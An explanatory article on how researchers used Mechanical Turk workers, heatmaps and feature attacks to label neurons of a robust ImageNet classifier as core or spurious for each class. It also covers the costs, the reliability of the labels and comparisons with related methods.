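# Crowdsourced labelling of core and spurious neural features in ImageNet classifiers

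## What makes a visual feature part of an object or part of its context?

Crowdsourced labelling of core and spurious neural features is a method for finding which visual patterns an image classifier depends on, and whether those patterns belong to the objects it names. Researchers at the University of Maryland developed it between 2021 and 2023. They picked single neurons near the output of a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and showed paid online workers the photographs that activated each neuron most strongly. The workers judged whether the neuron was responding to the object or to something around it. Singla and Feizi (2021) introduced the method on some of ImageNet's classes in *Salient ImageNet*, and Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) extended it to all of them in *Spuriosity Rankings*.

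### ImageNet and the last layer of a classifier

The version of ImageNet discussed here comes from an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and used crowd workers to check which of 1,000 categories each one showed. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. No category contains another, so "dog" is not a class because Chihuahua is. Each photograph has exactly one label, however many things it shows. The training set holds about 1.3 million photographs, or about 1,300 per class.

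An ImageNet classifier takes in a photograph and produces 1,000 scores, one per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Many layers of neurons connect the pixels to the scores, and each neuron computes a number from the previous layer's outputs. Singla and Feizi studied the penultimate layer, the last one before the scores. In the network they used, ResNet-50, this layer has 2,048 neurons. Each of these neurons is a neural feature, and the number it produces for an image is its activation.

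The step from this layer to the scores is simple. If r₁(x), r₂(x) and so on are the activations for image x, then up to a constant the score for class i is

score_i(x) = w_i1 · r₁(x) + w_i2 · r₂(x) + … + w_i2048 · r₂₀₄₈(x)

where training has fixed the weights w, which stay the same for every image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the otter class has a weight of 0.5 on a neuron that responds to fur and 0.3 on a neuron that responds to rippling water. A photograph with activations of 2 for fur and 4 for water then gains 1.0 from the fur and 1.2 from the water. The sum has no place for the fact that fur belongs to an otter and water does not. Any pattern that helped to sort the training images can earn a weight.

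A classifier can label an object correctly by relying on its context. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that if most photographs of cows show them on grass, a classifier can score well on cows by detecting grass, which is not the intended solution. The usual test doesn't catch this because the test photographs come from the same kinds of source as the training photographs and have the same grass in them. A bigger dataset doesn't necessarily help either, since cows stand on grass in large collections too. The paper reports that such shortcut opportunities survive when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

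*Corner Cases* (2025) describes a crude test that paints the labelled object out of an ImageNet photograph and checks whether models still give its label. They often did for snorkel, bobsled, gondola, volleyball and potter's wheel, among others, but accuracy fell for the Chihuahua, the basset and the box turtle. The surroundings are therefore enough for models to predict some classes, but the test does not show which part of the surroundings they rely on. Labelling single neurons is meant to identify that part.

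### Parts of the object and things that come along with it

Singla and Feizi define core features as the visual features that are "always a part of the object definition". Spurious features tend to appear with the object but are not part of it. In their recurring example, the class "band aid", photographs usually show the bandage on somebody's hand, so fingers are good evidence for the label. The adhesive strip is a core feature, but fingers are spurious because they are not part of a bandage.

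A feature is core if its pattern belongs to the object that the class names, and spurious otherwise, wherever it appears in the image. Some spurious features are in the background, such as ground, sky and water, but others are in the foreground, such as fingers or the food on a plate.

Singla and Feizi's first attempt to explain the difference between core and spurious features to crowd workers went wrong. In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, they told workers that a spurious attribute was one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for the class "dog", which fit the definition, since a dog with its legs out of frame is still a dog. Under this definition, a feature was core only if it was necessary for recognition. Hardly any single part of an animal is, because the head, the coat and the outline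 can each identify it alone, so a worker who applied the rule strictly could have marked every part of the dog as spurious.

For the main study, Singla and Feizi changed the question so that a core attribute was one that is part of the relevant object definition, and a spurious attribute was one that is not. Limbs are part of a dog, so they count as core even if people can recognise the dog without them.

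Under the new wording, the label no longer indicates how useful a pattern is for telling classes apart. Fur is core for an otter but does little to distinguish it from a beaver, while water is spurious for an otter but may distinguish it rather well from a squirrel. Wang and colleagues describe a core feature as one "essential to the class object" and explain that this means part of the object. Only the explanation fits the dog's limbs, which are part of the dog but inessential by the pilot's test.

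### The same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another

Whether a neuron is core or spurious depends on the class. Wang and colleagues give the example of neuron 595 in their network, which responds to flowers. It is core for "daisy", where the flower is the object, but spurious for "monarch butterfly", where the flower is what the insect is sitting on. Similarly, water is spurious for an otter but not for a lakeshore, and the metal body of a car is spurious for "car wheel" but core for the classes of car.

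Annotators therefore label class-feature pairs, in which one neuron is considered for one class. In ImageNet, features that are spurious for one class are often core for another. Wang and colleagues found that this was true of 63.8% of the spurious features they identified. A neuron can also be spurious for several classes. Workers in Singla and Feizi's study labelled neuron 925 spurious for the drake, the black swan, the American coot, the red-breasted merganser and the hippopotamus, all of which spend much of their time on or in water.

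Many earlier tests of spurious features treat one attribute as spurious for the whole dataset. In Waterbirds, a benchmark for telling water birds from land birds, that attribute is the background. This works with two classes and a known spurious attribute, but not with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because much of what surrounds the object in one class is itself the object in another.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, base an objection on this dependence on the list of classes. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that used a causal notion. The others called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (44% of the papers), was not relevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or would not be used by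 a person (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang put Singla and Feizi in the relevance group and complain that "relevant" is left undefined in the phrase about the relevant object definition.

Their example is an ImageNet photograph of a person posing with a catch, labelled "tench" (a freshwater fish). ImageNet has classes for "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but none for "angler" or "person", so only the fish can be relevant. With a different list of classes, the person would be the object and the fish would be the accessory. In their view, relevance comes from how the researchers interpret the task, not from the image.

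They are right about where the label comes from, and the daisy and butterfly examples in the Maryland work show the same thing. How much this matters depends on how the label is used. The label is sound enough as a record of how a pattern relates to a named class, and people without training can supply it. But it cannot by itself establish that a classifier should not use the pattern. That also requires a claim about where the classifier will be used and whether tench there will appear with anglers.

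### The formal definition and its gaps

Singla and Feizi also offer a definition in terms of probability, which they say their crowd studies did not need. Let L be the label, C the core features and S the spurious features of an image. In their graph, C is connected to both L and S, and L and S have no direct link to each other. It follows that, given the core features, the label and the spurious features are independent:

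P(L, S | C) = P(L | C) · P(S | C)

Water in an image makes the label "otter" more likely, but once the animal's head, coat and tail are known, the water should add no further evidence. This follows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that when two things are correlated and neither causes the other, a common cause explains the correlation, which disappears when that cause is held fixed. Here the core features (the head, coat and tail) are treated as the common cause.

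The graph comes from *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, in which Khani and Liang (2020) studied a strict case where the core features fully determine both the label and the spurious feature. They proved that even then, removing the spurious feature can reduce accuracy when there are fewer training examples than features, and they used a small example to show why.

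In a simple example, the quantity to predict is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1. Many sets of weights fit it exactly, and the training rule picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

- Without s, the rule puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. The model predicts 2z₁ and ignores z₂, which it has never seen vary.
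- With s, the rule puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². The model predicts z₁ + s, which works out as 2z₁ + αz₂.

The correct weight on z₂ is 2, and the model with the spurious feature comes closer to it only when α lies between 0 and 4. The spurious feature carried some information about a core feature that was missing from the training data. Khani and Liang also trained neural networks on three datasets. In one, made up of celebrity photographs, the task was to detect lipstick and the spurious feature was earrings. Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy and affected some groups much more than others. When they kept it, accuracy dropped substantially if they changed the spurious feature at test time.

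So a spurious feature can be useful even in the simple case, and photographs are more complicated. Singla and Feizi call their formal definition incomplete, because in practice there may be confounding factors that the graph leaves out. For example, water appears in otter photographs because of where otters live and where photographers look for them, not because of the otters' fur, and the graph has no node for either factor. The independence also assumes that the core features are visible. Khani and Liang note that when core features are noisy, even the best possible model needs the spurious ones. If the otter is a brown smudge in the distance, for instance, the river is still evidence that the smudge is an otter.

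The workers judged whether a visual feature was part of an object, and the numbers in the studies are based on those judgments. The workers did not test independence, so the graph is better read as an explanation of why their judgments might matter.

### Why researchers labelled neurons and not images

People could find spurious cues in ImageNet photographs by looking at them, but there are more than a million images, and Russakovsky and colleagues had already judged it infeasible to annotate the location of every object, let alone trace outlines. The competition did supply boxes around the labelled object for part of the training set, for a task added in 2011 to test whether algorithms had learned what the object looks like rather than its context. But a box around an otter only separates the otter from everything else. It doesn't show whether a classifier uses the water, the riverbank or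 neither, and annotators would have to mark each cue in a separate round.

According to Singla and Feizi, most earlier work on such failures began with people listing possible cues. Paid annotators then marked the cues in the images, and researchers sometimes had to collect new photographs, such as cows on beaches, to test a suspected cue. This process is slow and expensive for 1,000 classes.

It also depends on somebody thinking of the right cue. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate the patterns a model will associate with each class, because nobody can take in a million images at once and because the patterns people use may differ from those a model uses. Of the cues they found, water is easy to guess for an otter, but human hands are harder to guess for a rhinoceros beetle, although they make sense in hindsight because people like to be photographed holding large beetles.

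When labelling starts from neurons, a person only has to recognise patterns the classifier has already learned, which is much easier than predicting them. The weights in the last layer indicate which neurons matter for which class. Once a person has labelled a neuron for a class, a computer can calculate its activation for every photograph in that class. With five neurons per class, all of ImageNet comes to 5,000 class-feature pairs. The approach assumes that each neuron responds to something a person can recognise, which is why the Maryland group took its neurons from a robust model, a classifier whose training included images altered to fool it.

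Newer work has returned to lists of candidate cues, now written by a language model. *SpurLens* (2025), which looks for spurious cues in AI systems that handle both images and text, has GPT-4 name objects and background elements that commonly appear with a class. GPT-4 then answers three questions about each candidate: whether it can exist without the class object, whether it is part of that object, and whether nearly all instances of it occur with that object. *SpurLens* keeps a candidate only if the answers are yes, no and no. The second question is the criterion Singla and Feizi adopted after the problem with the dog's limbs. The list takes little effort to produce, but it describes what tends to appear with an object in general, so the system must then be tested to see whether the cue affects it.

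Both approaches have trouble with cues that have no definite location in the image. *SpurLens* discards candidates such as sunlight because an object detector cannot easily find them. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as a person's gender or race, which a highlighted region of the image does not show.

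## Which neurons were shown to annotators, and how were they made visible?

The 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer and ImageNet's 1,000 classes form about two million class-feature pairs, so Singla and Feizi needed a way to select the few that matter. They also needed neurons that crowd workers could understand from a few images, and this second requirement determined which network they used.

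### A network trained on altered images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training images. Adversarial training first alters each image in whatever way most increases the network's error, within a fixed limit, and then trains the network on the altered version. If θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the alteration and ℓ for the loss (a number that measures how wrong the prediction is), the aim is to find

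min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 3 of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of size 3 spread evenly over the image moves each value by less than 0.008, or about two of the 256 brightness levels on a screen. Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 trained in this way.

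Adversarial training makes a network robust to changes people can't see, so the network should come to rely on patterns people can see. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* by changing a photograph or random noise to raise the activation of one penultimate neuron. With an ordinary network, the result often looked meaningless or much like the starting image, but with a robust network, recognisable patterns appeared, such as stripes or red limbs. The same neuron produced the same pattern from different starting images, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. *Feature Purification* (2020) explains this theoretically by arguing that ordinary training leaves dense mixtures of visually meaningless patterns in the network's features, and that adversarial training removes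 them.

There is less evidence from people outside the research teams. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) introduced Barlow, a tool that uses a robust model's neurons to explain a classifier's errors. They compared neurons from robust and ordinary networks on five classes and judged the robust ones much easier to interpret, but did not test that comparison with human subjects. They showed 1,200 visualisations of robust neurons to 312 crowd workers, whose average ratings for ease of understanding and for confidence were above 3 for more than 800 of them, but the workers didn't always agree on what they saw. They found one scuba-diver neuron easy to describe, yet their short descriptions of it were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

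Robust models are also less accurate. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, a robust ResNet-50 classified 57.90% of ImageNet's test images correctly, against 76.13% for an ordinary one. Few people would deploy the robust model, so its neurons are useful mainly as detectors of visual patterns. Singla and colleagues suggest treating them as attributes of the data, which another network may or may not use. Separate tests are needed to establish whether it does.

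### Choosing five neurons per class

Singla and Feizi ranked the neurons for each class by feature importance. For class i and neuron j, this is

importance(i, j) = r̄_j(i) × w_ij

where r̄_j(i) is the neuron's average activation over the training images that the robust model predicts as class i, and w_ij is the neuron's weight for that class. Here is an example for the class "otter" with invented numbers:

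| The neuron responds to | Average activation | Weight for "otter" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Rippling water | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Whiskers | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Grass | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Car wheels | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.06 |

The whisker neuron has the largest weight but is seldom active, perhaps because most of the otters are too far away. The grass neuron is the most active but barely affects the otter score. Fur and water rank highest because both are common in the images and the network gives both a fair amount of weight. A class score is a sum of activations times weights, so a neuron's importance is its average contribution to that score. The importance values of all 2,048 neurons add up to the average score for the class, apart from a constant.

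The ranking therefore favours patterns that are common in a class over patterns that matter a great deal in a few images. A cue with an activation of 6 in 5% of the images and 0 in the rest averages only 0.3. The ranking also does not compare a class with its rivals, so a water neuron that adds as much to the score for "beaver" as to the score for "otter" may rank high for both without helping to separate them.

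Singla and Feizi kept the five most important neurons for each class. They found spurious features at all five ranks, with more at ranks four and five than at higher ranks, and concluded that a thorough audit may need to look beyond the top five. A class with no spurious feature among its top five neurons could still have one at a lower rank.

To save money, they began with 232 classes, or 1,160 class-feature pairs. They measured accuracy by class for an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, grouping the images once by true label and once by prediction. They took the 50 most accurate and 50 least accurate classes from each of the four lists, and merging the lists left 232. Because these classes were chosen for their extreme accuracies, percentages calculated from them don't apply to ImageNet as a whole. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) later ran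 the same selection on the other 768 classes.

### Why not choose the neurons linked to errors?

Barlow chooses neurons differently. It takes the images of one class and keeps the 20 neurons whose activations most reduce uncertainty about whether the network misclassified an image, as measured by mutual information. It then fits a small decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules about these activations, to find groups of images with many errors.

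For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.85% of the training images labelled "purse". Among the images that barely activated a neuron for buckles, the error rate was 41.79%, and this group contained 64% of all the purse errors. Barlow can find spurious features in the same way. Of the images that the network classified as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, 20.93% showed something else. This rose to 31.84% among images with a low activation of a neuron for dog collars.

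In both cases the network made errors, and its error rate differed between images with and without the cue. Suppose instead that every otter photograph in a dataset contains water, and that the network labels all of them correctly because of the water. With no errors, no neuron has any mutual information with the error variable, so Barlow identifies none. If the network does get a few of these images wrong, the water neuron's activation still doesn't distinguish them from the rest, because they all contain water. Feature importance would rank the neuron high in both cases, because it is strongly active and has a positive weight. Singla and Feizi give this limitation of Barlow as their reason for dropping the error variable.

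Barlow can also find features that feature importance is likely to miss. For "maillot", a close-fitting one-piece garment, the error rate rose from 65.92% to 75.64% when a neuron for water was strongly active, perhaps because water adds to the scores of other classes. If the neuron's weight for "maillot" is small or negative, it would never rank in the top five by feature importance. Feature importance only finds patterns that push a network towards a class, so it is useful for finding what the network relies on when it gives a particular label, while Barlow is better for finding out why the network fails.

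### Three views of the same neuron

Workers saw each neuron in three ways. The simplest was a row of the five photographs that activated the neuron most among the training images predicted as the class. Because all five were predicted as the same class, the same neuron can look quite different from task to task. For example, the flower neuron that Wang and colleagues describe would appear with daisies in one task and butterflies in another.

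Photographs alone are often ambiguous because images of one class have many things in common. Singla and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose top images all contain sky, water and ground. To see which of these the neuron responds to, they used a heatmap, and Singla and Feizi did the same. It relies on the way a ResNet-50 computes its penultimate layer. Each neuron's activation is the average of a small grid of numbers, one for each region of the image, and the network discards the grid after taking the average. The heatmap is made from that grid in three steps:

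1. Take the neuron's grid of values for the image.
2. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. The result is the neural activation map.
3. Convert the map to colours and lay it over the photograph, with red for the highest values.

For the neuron with sky, water and ground, the red fell on the ground. The same maps later served as masks for corrupting parts of images, but here they only showed workers where to look. Because each image's map is rescaled separately, red marks where the neuron responds most within that photograph, not whether the response is strong compared with other photographs.

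A heatmap can also cover more than one thing. In Singla and Feizi's example, a neuron's heatmap for a photograph of a cougar covered both the animal and some wires. One likely reason is that the heatmap's grid is only 7 by 7 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each value covers a block 32 pixels wide, which is too coarse to trace a thin wire. The ambiguity matters here because the cougar is core and the wires are spurious. It matters less in an example from the Barlow study, where the heatmaps fell on a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. The label would be the same whichever of these the neuron detects, because all of them are parts of the monkey.

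The feature attack was meant to settle such cases. It starts from one of the five photographs and changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation:

maximise r_j(x′) over images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 500

The method is gradient ascent. At each step, a program calculates how the activation would respond to a small change in each pixel value, then shifts the image in the direction that raises the activation fastest. Singla and Feizi used 25 steps with a step size of 40, while the Barlow study had used 500 steps with a step size of 1. The limit of 500 on how far the image can change probably has no effect, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two images of this size are more than about 388 apart. The number and size of the steps therefore determine how far the image changes.

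A feature attack makes large, visible changes to an image that exaggerate whatever the neuron detects. Despite its name, it isn't meant to fool the network. Adversarial training, by contrast, makes tiny changes that raise the network's error. In the cougar photograph, the feature attack exaggerated the wires, so the neuron is spurious for "cougar". Feature attacks depend on the robust model, because in an ordinary network they tend to produce patterns that people can't interpret.

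Workers relied mostly on the heatmaps. In the Barlow study, 43.18% of 5,971 answers named the heatmap as the most useful view, 17.67% named the feature attack, and 32.14% chose both. The gap was much wider in Singla and Feizi's study, where workers had to give reasons for their answers. They used "highlighted", the study's name for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, but "amplified", its name for the feature attacks, only 29 times. This is partly because the instructions told workers they could ignore the amplified images unless the red region covered several objects.

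### Cues that the views cannot show

Besides signals of gender and race, a heatmap can miss lighting, blur and photographic style, which have no particular location in the image. The feature attack might exaggerate a colour cast, but a worker would have to recognise it as a property of the whole picture. In a separate part of the Barlow study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft examined classes with the same three views. One suggested that the model did well on water jugs only when the photographs were professional or had a clean background. Professional photography is a plausible cue, but a heatmap could not show it by highlighting a region of the image.

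Some neurons also respond to more than one thing. Four of the 14 practitioners couldn't describe the neurons for one of the two groups of images they were given, either because a neuron seemed to combine several concepts, such as sky and wires, or because they couldn't see how the images' appearance related to its activation. They said they would have liked more than five examples. Crowd workers judging a class-feature pair also saw only five, all chosen from the images that activated the neuron most strongly, so a second pattern that activates it less strongly might not appear.

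A cue can also be spread over many neurons. If thirty neurons each respond a little to snow, it may be that none of them reaches the top five for "snowmobile", even if together they contribute more than any neuron that does. A later method, neural PCA, looks for combinations of neurons instead of taking them one at a time.

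## What were the annotators asked, and how reliable were their answers?

Singla and Feizi turned each class-feature pair into one short Mechanical Turk task with two panels. The left panel illustrated the neuron with five photographs, their heatmaps and their feature attacks. The right panel described the class, with its names and definition from WordNet, a broader category such as "invertebrates", links to Wikipedia and three more photographs of the object. Many workers would have needed the right panel to tell which parts of a picture belonged to the object, since few people know what a titi (a monkey) or an oystercatcher (a wading bird) looks like.

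The worker then answered three questions:

1. Does the red region of the heatmaps fall on some part of the main object, on some other object, or on the background?
2. How confident is the worker in that answer, on a scale from 1 (slightly) to 5 (completely)?
3. What are the reasons for the answer?

Workers only had to locate the pattern, not name it or know anything about classifiers. That makes the task easy for people without training, but a misleading heatmap leads to a misleading label.

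Singla and Feizi gave examples for each answer to the first question. A cat's whiskers and a lobster's legs are parts of the main object. A baby in a bassinet, a tree branch under a bird and graffiti on a freight car are other objects. Greenery behind a grasshopper and water behind an albatross are background. Some of these examples settle cases that people might otherwise have decided differently. For instance, someone could reasonably count graffiti as part of the car it is painted on. In such cases the labels partly reflect the researchers' view of where an object ends.

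The form had no "I can't tell" option, so a worker who saw no clear pattern still had to choose one of the three answers. They could show doubt only by giving a low confidence rating or by saying so in the written reason.

Five workers judged each pair. Singla and Feizi labelled the neuron core for that class if at least three workers chose the main object, and spurious if at least three chose "other object" or "background". Because those two answers were counted together, five votes always produced a majority. The confidence ratings did not affect the label.

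### Two rounds for about $2,500

The first round, published in 2021, covered the 232 classes with the highest and lowest accuracies. The second, which Singla and colleagues published in 2022 in *Core Risk Minimization*, used the same procedure for the other 768. Annotators earned $0.10 a task in both rounds.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 768 |
| Class-feature pairs | 1,160 | 3,840 |
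| Answers, at five per pair | 5,800 | 19,200 |
| Workers | 205 | 137 |
| Pay, at $0.10 per answer | $580 | $1,920 |

The labels for all of ImageNet therefore cost about $2,500, or 50 cents per pair, before Amazon's fees and the bonuses that Singla and Feizi offered for detailed reasons. Having five workers answer one such question about each of the 1.3 million training photographs would have cost $650,000 and covered only one cue per photograph.

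Singla and Feizi report that the 205 workers in the first round completed an average of 5.66 tasks each, which is probably too low. It implies a total of about 1,160 tasks, which is the number of pairs, but collecting five answers per pair would take 5,800 tasks, or about 28 per worker. They probably divided the number of pairs, rather than the number of tasks, by the number of workers. For the second round, Wang and colleagues report an average of 140.15 tasks for 137 workers, which is consistent with the total of 19,200.

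The second round therefore relied on fewer people, each doing far more work. Five different workers judged each pair, and the average worker judged 140 of the 3,840 pairs, so one person's habits could affect many labels. The published figures do not show how unevenly the work was spread.

Average pay was $8 an hour in both rounds. At $0.10 a task, that is 80 tasks an hour, or 45 seconds each. In that time a worker had to look over fifteen images for the neuron, take in the class description, choose an answer and write a reason for it.

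Singla and Feizi used two quality controls. They admitted only workers with at least 1,000 earlier tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%, and they rejected short or generic reasons. These controls filter out careless workers, but neither compares an answer with a known correct one, so a careful worker who misread a heatmap would have passed.

### The Alpine ibex: three votes against two

Wang and colleagues put the annotations on the project's website, Salient Imagenet, which has a page for each pair with the images and all five answers. One of these pairs is Salient Imagenet's *feature 389* and the class "Alpine ibex", a wild mountain goat. The neuron ranks third in importance for this class. Here are the five answers:

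| Answer | Confidence | Reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | 4 | The red is on the ibex's leg and head |
| Background | 3 | The ibex is the main object, but the red is on the background |
| Background | 5 | The red is on the mountain behind the ibex |
| Main object | 3 | The red is on the ibex |
| Separate object | 5 | The red is on the mountain, which is not part of the ibex |

Two workers voted for the main object, two for the background and one for a separate object. Merging the background and separate-object votes broke the tie, so the published label is "spurious", the same as if all five workers had agreed on it. The merge was sensible here, since two of the three workers in the majority named the same mountain and disagreed only about whether to call it background.

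The two workers in the minority may not have been careless either. When an ibex is standing on a mountain, a heatmap made of blocks 32 pixels wide can easily cover both its legs and the rock beneath them. Workers who saw only photographs of ibexes had little other evidence for deciding whether the feature was the animal or the rock.

The other classes provide better evidence. *Core Risk Minimization* shows a neuron that Singla and colleagues interpret as a mountain detector. It is spurious for the Alpine ibex, the ski and the marmot, and core for classes such as valley and volcano. If this is the same neuron, as seems likely, the majority was right about the ibex. Valleys have mountains but seldom ibexes, so the answer would have been fairly obvious to workers who saw photographs of both classes side by side. But each task showed only one class, and the procedure never combined what workers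 learned about a neuron from different classes.

How much could a different group of five change the result? Suppose that 60% of all eligible workers would call a given pair spurious, and that each worker judges independently. The chance that at least three of five do so is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

so about a third of such groups would have labelled the pair core. If 80% of workers would call it spurious, the chance of the opposite label falls to about 6%, and at 90% it is below 1%.

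These small chances still matter because most of the 5,000 pairs are core. If 4,000 pairs were truly core and each worker had a 20% chance of getting one wrong, about 230 core pairs would end up labelled spurious, a large number compared with the 630 pairs that did receive that label. With a 10% chance of error per worker, only about 34 would. This calculation assumes mistakes are independent. If all five workers see the same misleading heatmap, they may all make the same mistake, and adding votes wouldn't help.

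### How often did the workers disagree?

The published accounts of the two rounds include no rate of agreement between workers, and neither does the description in Salient Imagenet of how the project obtained its annotations. But Singla and Feizi released the anonymised answers from their study with the dataset, so others can calculate a rate for those classes.

Seventeen of the website's pages contain nine unanimous votes, three votes of four to one and five of three to two. They are not a random sample, so these numbers are no estimate of the overall rate. They are more useful for showing why workers disagreed. These are the five closest votes, with the average confidence of the workers on each side:

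| Class | What was in dispute | Votes for core (confidence) | Votes for spurious (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine ibex | The animal or the mountain | 2 (3.5) | 3 (4.3) |
| Sunglasses | The glasses or the wearer's face | 2 (3.5) | 3 (3.7) |
| Mountain tent | The tent or the land around it | 2 (3.5) | 3 (4.3) |
| Walker hound | The dog's legs or the background | 3 (4.3) | 2 (4.0) |
| Trash can | Whether labels on the can are part of it | 3 (5.0) | 2 (4.0) |

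The side with more votes was also more confident in every case, so weighting the votes by confidence would not have changed any of these labels.

In most of these cases, workers disagreed about what the red region covered. For Salient Imagenet's *feature 425* and sunglasses, for example, one worker thought the red was mostly on the glasses and another thought it was mainly in the middle of the faces. Sunglasses sit in the middle of a face, so both could describe the same heatmap. The feature attacks might have distinguished the two interpretations, since attacks on a face neuron and a lens neuron should exaggerate different things, but workers didn't mention the attacks in any of the five reasons.

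For the trash can, by contrast, workers disagreed about whether a sticker on a can is part of the can, and more images or a sharper heatmap would not resolve that. Both workers who voted against the majority on Salient Imagenet's *feature 124* wrote that the red was on the labels, and one worker in the majority wrote that it was on the front of the can. These descriptions are compatible. The nearest example in the instructions, graffiti on a freight car, suggests that a sticker is a separate object, so the majority may have gone against the researchers' rule.

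Merging "other object" with "background" probably loses little, because workers did not use the two answers consistently. Neuron 1541, for example, responds to tree branches in two classes. For the titi, three workers called the branch a separate object and one called it background, according to Salient Imagenet's *feature 1541*. For the bulbul, a songbird, four workers called it background and one called it a separate object, according to Salient Imagenet's *feature 1541*. The instructions had listed a tree branch as an example of a separate object. Merging the two answers gives nine of the ten votes across both classes the same label.

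### What the written reasons are worth

Some accepted reasons don't support the vote they accompany. All five workers judged Salient Imagenet's *feature 1042* to be core for the class "hook", but one gave "Focus on chain" as the reason, and a chain is not part of a hook. Another wrote only "Q1 response based on images 1-5". All five also labelled Salient Imagenet's *feature 1468* as background for the oystercatcher, though one of them wrote about the surroundings of an albatross. That worker may have taken the albatross from the instructions, which included an example of one with water behind it, or copied the reason from another task.

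Other reasons look like templates. On the Salient Imagenet page for the Walker hound, a worker wrote that the intensity of red was clearly high "on some part of the other object", and the page for the crayfish has the same sentence with "main" in place of "other". A worker who does 140 tasks will naturally reuse wording, and may still judge each task carefully. But for two mountain-tent neurons, a worker gave the same reason, word for word, that the focus was on the tent. For one of them, *feature 1239*, the other four workers all saw mountains or other background.

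Confidence ratings sometimes show doubt that a unanimous vote hides. All five workers chose the main object for Salient Imagenet's *feature 1127* and the bison, but their ratings were 5, 5, 2, 4 and 1. The two who gave the lowest ratings explained that the red in the heatmap also covered a large area around the animal. The label "core" may be right, but it rests on a heatmap that these two workers found too vague to trust.

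The high count of "highlighted" in the workers' reasons is weak evidence of how they reached their answers, because the first question asked about the red region in the "Highlighted visual attributes" and many workers repeated its wording. The 29 mentions of "amplified" are more informative. They amount to one per 200 answers if the first round produced 5,800 answers, so very few workers reported using the view that was meant to settle ambiguous heatmaps.

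### Six photographs and no heatmap

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) describes a similar study, run by a group at MIT at about the same time, that used a different way of showing people what a neuron detects. The group first replaced the weights in the last layer of a ResNet-50 with a new set in which most weights are zero, so that each ImageNet class depended on 20 to 30 neurons instead of 2,048. This reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network slightly, from 74.03% to 72.24%.

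They then used Mechanical Turk to find out what the remaining neurons detected. For each neuron, they took two classes that relied on it and showed annotators three photographs from each that strongly activated the neuron, with the class names but without heatmaps. Annotators judged whether the six photographs shared a visual pattern, described it in their own words, and marked it as part of the object or part of the surroundings for each class. As in the Maryland studies, the last judgement applied to a pair of class and neuron.

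Like the Maryland heatmaps, the second class helps to show what the neuron detects in the photographs. If a neuron responds to photographs of otters and also to photographs of docks, it can't be detecting fur. A second class would have helped with the ibex too.

Singla and Feizi object that photographs from different classes may still share several patterns. If the two classes are otter and beaver, all six photographs may show water, brown fur, whiskers and a riverbank, and without a heatmap an annotator cannot tell which of these the neuron detects. The objection is sound for classes that resemble each other, and those are often the classes that share neurons. But a study could combine the two approaches by showing heatmaps for photographs from two classes, which would narrow down the pattern in both ways, though each task would take longer.

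Their other objection, that the method cannot analyse ordinary networks, is less convincing. Wong and colleagues fitted the simplified layer to both an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, and report that annotators identified many patterns that standard ImageNet classifiers rely on.

Annotators recognised a shared pattern in 20% more cases when the network had the simplified last layer, and they marked a smaller share of the patterns as part of the surroundings. These annotators could answer "no pattern". Some neurons in the Maryland studies must have been equally unclear to the workers, but every one was labelled core or spurious.

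Wong and colleagues also tested some of the annotators' findings on the network. Annotators had marked a chain-link fence as surroundings for "ballplayer" and water as surroundings for "snorkel". When the researchers edited these patterns into photographs of other things, the network with the simplified layer changed its predictions to "ballplayer" and "snorkel". The photographs shown are selected examples, but they support the annotators' reading of those two neurons.

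#### Can people predict a network from its neurons?

In the Maryland task, answers can be checked only against what other workers chose. Wong and colleagues ran a separate test in which answers could be checked against the network's output. Annotators saw five neurons that the network used for some class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then picked which of three photographs seemed to match best. The correct photograph was the one to which the network gave the highest probability for that class.

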